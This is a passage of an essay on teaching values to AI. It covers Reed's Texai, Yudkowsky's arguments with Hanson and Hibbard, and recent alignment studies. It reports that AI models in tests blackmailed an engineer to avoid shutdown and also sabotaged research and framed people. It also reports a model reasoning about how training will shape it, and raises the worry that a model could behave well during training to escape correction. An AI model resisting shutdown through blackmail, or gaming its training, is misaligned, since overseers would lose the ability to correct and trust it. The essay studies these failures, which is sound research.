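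Nobody would teach these agents. Instead, each would keep a log that others could check for tampering, and its peers would repeat its work to check the result. An auditing agent could ban any node that misbehaved. This allows strangers to cooperate without trusting one another, but only on work that has a correct result. Two nodes that process the same transactions in the same order, for example, should build the same block. No such calculation could settle how the network ought to divide its rewards, and Reed left that decision to people elected by the network's participants.

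## Why critics doubted that taught values would last

Reed's plans for Texai included no method for teaching values, so critics had no method to attack. The main objections to taught values come from Yudkowsky's arguments with the economist Robin Hanson and with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Both held views close to Reed's. Hanson defended Cyc, and Hibbard wanted carefully chosen people to teach young AIs.

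### What "do not harm people" leaves out

Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, listed his positions for Hanson without most of the arguments. He held that English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe a Friendly AI's values. He also held that intelligence is about being able to learn and is "especially not about tape-recording lots of parsed English sentences a la Cyc". He thought early AI researchers had recorded what people know because people can recite that more easily than how they learn.

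In August 2008, Yudkowsky explained the trouble with stated values in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He used the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach an AI what to do about her, because nobody then kept breathing with most of their brain destroyed. The people labelling the pictures would never have needed the moral considerations that her case raises. A mentor writing down rules has the same difficulty, and cannot include an exception they have never thought of.

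Hanson had defended Cyc on his blog ten days before Yudkowsky's list, in a post he said was influenced by an email conversation with Reed. Lenat held that a program must know a lot before it can learn much, and Hanson found this plausible. He expected anyone running a serious AI project to want Cyc's contents, even if they had to translate them into another form.

Yudkowsky replied that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things no chimpanzee can learn. Language models have since learned common sense from ordinary writing without starting from a system like Cyc. This counts against Hanson's forecast, but not against the idea that a learner needs to know a lot.

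Hanson was defending Cyc as a route to intelligence, but its kind of knowledge could also help a machine apply the values it is taught. Suppose a mentor teaches a household robot the rule "do not harm people", and the robot has all the common sense Hanson could want. Someone tells it to clean the bathroom with bleach and an ammonia spray while a child is in the bath. The rule does not mention chemicals, but the robot can work out that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas that will injure the child if she breathes it, so it refuses. The defaults and contexts that Lenat built into Cyc could also deal with the case of a surgeon, who cuts people open without harming them in the sense the mentor meant.

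Now the robot looks after a 90-year-old woman who wants to stop taking a heart drug. Her doctor expects the drug to give her two more years, but it makes her sleep most of the day, and she asks the robot to leave it off her breakfast tray. Learning more medical facts won't help the robot decide whether this would harm her, because nobody disputes the facts. Its knowledge base may record that people want to live longer, that they want to be awake, and that they resent others deciding for them. Each is true by default, but here they conflict. Another entry might record that most doctors would respect her choice, but somebody would still have to teach the robot to do what most doctors would do, which is another value.

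Reed meant Texai to check its generalizations with a mentor. A robot that did this would not need a complete definition of harm in advance, but it would still have to notice when a case was unclear. If it had already classified withholding medicine as harm, it might crush a woman's pill into her porridge without seeing a reason to ask.

Yudkowsky had sounded more hopeful about common sense in September 2000. He thought Cyc would not know that people who try to imagine a triangular light bulb picture something with four or five sides. He regarded a powerful AI misreading an instruction as partly an extension of the same problem, and expected programmers to face that problem much earlier, when they tried to get a machine to count to three. By 2008 he wanted programmers to write a procedure for working out what humanity would want after reflection, instead of listing values, and to keep even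 their own attachment to individual freedom out of it. Hanson commented that the wish to follow such a procedure was still Yudkowsky's own. Programmers would also need a way to get the procedure into the machine, and Yudkowsky had conceded to Hibbard in 2003 that a theory of Friendly AI is unfinished until it specifies how to teach the AI.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the claim about English sentences. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. The researchers trained a model on text about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. They then tested it in a fictional company where it could blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down, a situation the constitution does not directly mention. The rate of blackmail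 fell from 65% to 19%.

So English prose can convey more about values than it states, at least to a learner that has already absorbed an enormous amount of human writing. Even then, a model that resorts to blackmail 19% of the time has not learned those values very well. Reed's design would have had much less to learn from, since Cyc held only the few million facts that people had entered, but people could have read and corrected what it stored. A language model stores what it learns in numerical weights, so nobody can look up its entry for "harm" and correct it.

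### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked the Singularity Institute for leaving the meaning of words such as "good" and "valid" to programmers, and so to the wealthy organizations that would employ them. Two days later Hibbard added that the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people, subject to public monitoring and to the kind of screening used for people who control major weapons. These teachers resemble Reed's mentors, although Hibbard's machines would get their values from rewards, while Reed's would presumably have got them from assertions.

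Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied the next day that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and useful work. He said he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

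The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell a smile from a smiley, but he doubted that it would classify them as its teachers wanted. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which allows 2^65536 different images. A concept of "smile" includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. Each labelled photograph rules out half of the remaining concepts, and a thousand photographs leave 2^(2^65536 − 1000). Some of these concepts count a smiley as a smile and others do not. Which one the machine adopts depends on how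 it generalizes, and more computing power does not change that.

The teachers also wouldn't get a chance to correct the AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody tells it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it would be weighing its teachers' "frantic frowns" against a galaxy full of smileys.

Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on agreement about what words apply to, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same consensus. People agree very clearly that a tiny smiley is not a human being. He had also given up hard-wiring. In his newer design, one group of learning processes keeps revising its criteria for who is human and who is happy, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes as human agree. Another group learns to make people happy by those criteria.

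Hibbard seems right about what the machine would know, since anything able to rebuild a galaxy could learn what people mean by "smile" and predict that the molecular kind would horrify them. But his own example shows why such knowledge is not enough. He would not swap his wife for a tape recording of her happy voice, because he cares about her, and the voice matters to him as a sign of how she is. A machine that cared only about the sound could know that she had gone and still keep playing the tape.

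Yudkowsky made much the same point in *Magical Categories*. He assumed for the sake of argument that the AI learns exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. He thought Hibbard's newer design would fail similarly, with the AI mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying yes. That conclusion seems too quick, because a counterfeit would first have to pass as a person by the current standard. Still, the processes that choose actions would earn more reward if that standard loosened, and Hibbard did not explain what would stop them from helping to loosen it.

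Cyc could record what people value without acting on it, and language models already show a similar gap. Kutasov and colleagues print a transcript in which a model puts its assigned goal of serving American interests first, even after writing that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail". The researchers tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better, and tested how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

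| Training material | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in situations much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals that discuss the ethics | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

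The most interesting result came from training the model on conversations in which a person has a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model then behaved better when it faced dilemmas of its own, and it did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on imitations of the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misaligned behaviour rose to 19%.

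This is encouraging for teachers who explain their reasons, but it also shows that good behaviour can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves its teachers with less to check.

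Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and people can still switch off the larger models. Yudkowsky's objection concerns models that people can no longer switch off. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

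### Values that change as the machine improves itself

In his list for Hanson, Yudkowsky also describes how a self-improving AI might lose its values. He was criticizing any project run by researchers with "shallow insights" and did not mention Reed. But the last step of Reed's 2002 plan was a seed AI, and Reed later wanted Texai to write its own machine code.

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI begins by improving itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable on balance, but some may also shift its values. Eventually it can guarantee what its changes will do, and its values become permanent, including any earlier shifts. This is probably because it judges changes by the values it already has, like the AI in his earlier example that resisted losing one of its three goals.

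Even a tiny risk matters if the AI takes it often enough. If each change has an independent probability p of altering the AI's values, the chance that they survive n changes is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, the values have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand changes, a 37% chance of surviving a million, and practically no chance of surviving a billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion, which is far too small to establish by testing. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion changes. It would cover how the AI chooses its actions, not how they turn out.

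Explicit knowledge helps a little here, because anyone can check that the new version of a machine still contains "do not harm people". But the words can stay the same while their meaning changes. Suppose the household robot reorganizes its knowledge base, notices that nearly every recorded harm is a bodily injury, and merges "harm" with "bodily injury". It now reasons faster and passes all its old tests, but the rule no longer covers emptying someone's bank account.

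To keep its values, a machine would need a reason to protect them and a reliable way to tell whether a change affects them. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and in 2006 he thought that "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve. He thought effective learning depends on things like mutations and crazy ideas, which are hard to reconcile with a proof. A reader named Tim, commenting on Yudkowsky's list, questioned whether self-improvement would keep accelerating. A program that learns to optimize its loops can improve all its code once and then have no further improvements to make. People might still be reviewing the code long afterwards, which would give them time to find the merged terms if they thought to look.

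Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed that an AI's values should not stay exactly as taught. Hibbard wanted them to evolve along with human values. Yudkowsky told him in 2003 that present-day people would almost certainly look like barbarians to people in the future, and that an AI needed the human capacity for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time". Such a capacity is harder to write down than a rule, but a mentor who made "do not harm people" permanent might also make permanent a poor idea of what harm is.

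Language models provide only an indirect test of this objection, because developers change their weights through further training, whereas Reed's seed AI would presumably have edited its own assertions. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, and that the model kept improving. But the exercises they chose for that round were meant to make the model less harmful, so the later training had the same aim as the earlier training. Training that rewards cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat under those conditions.

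There is some evidence that a language model can take an interest in what training will do to it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report finding this in transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. It did this unprompted, in tests that did not mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn it reward.

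GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A teacher would hope for this motive in a machine that has learned its lessons well, but the same reasoning could lead a machine that has learned them badly to behave well during training so that nobody corrects it.
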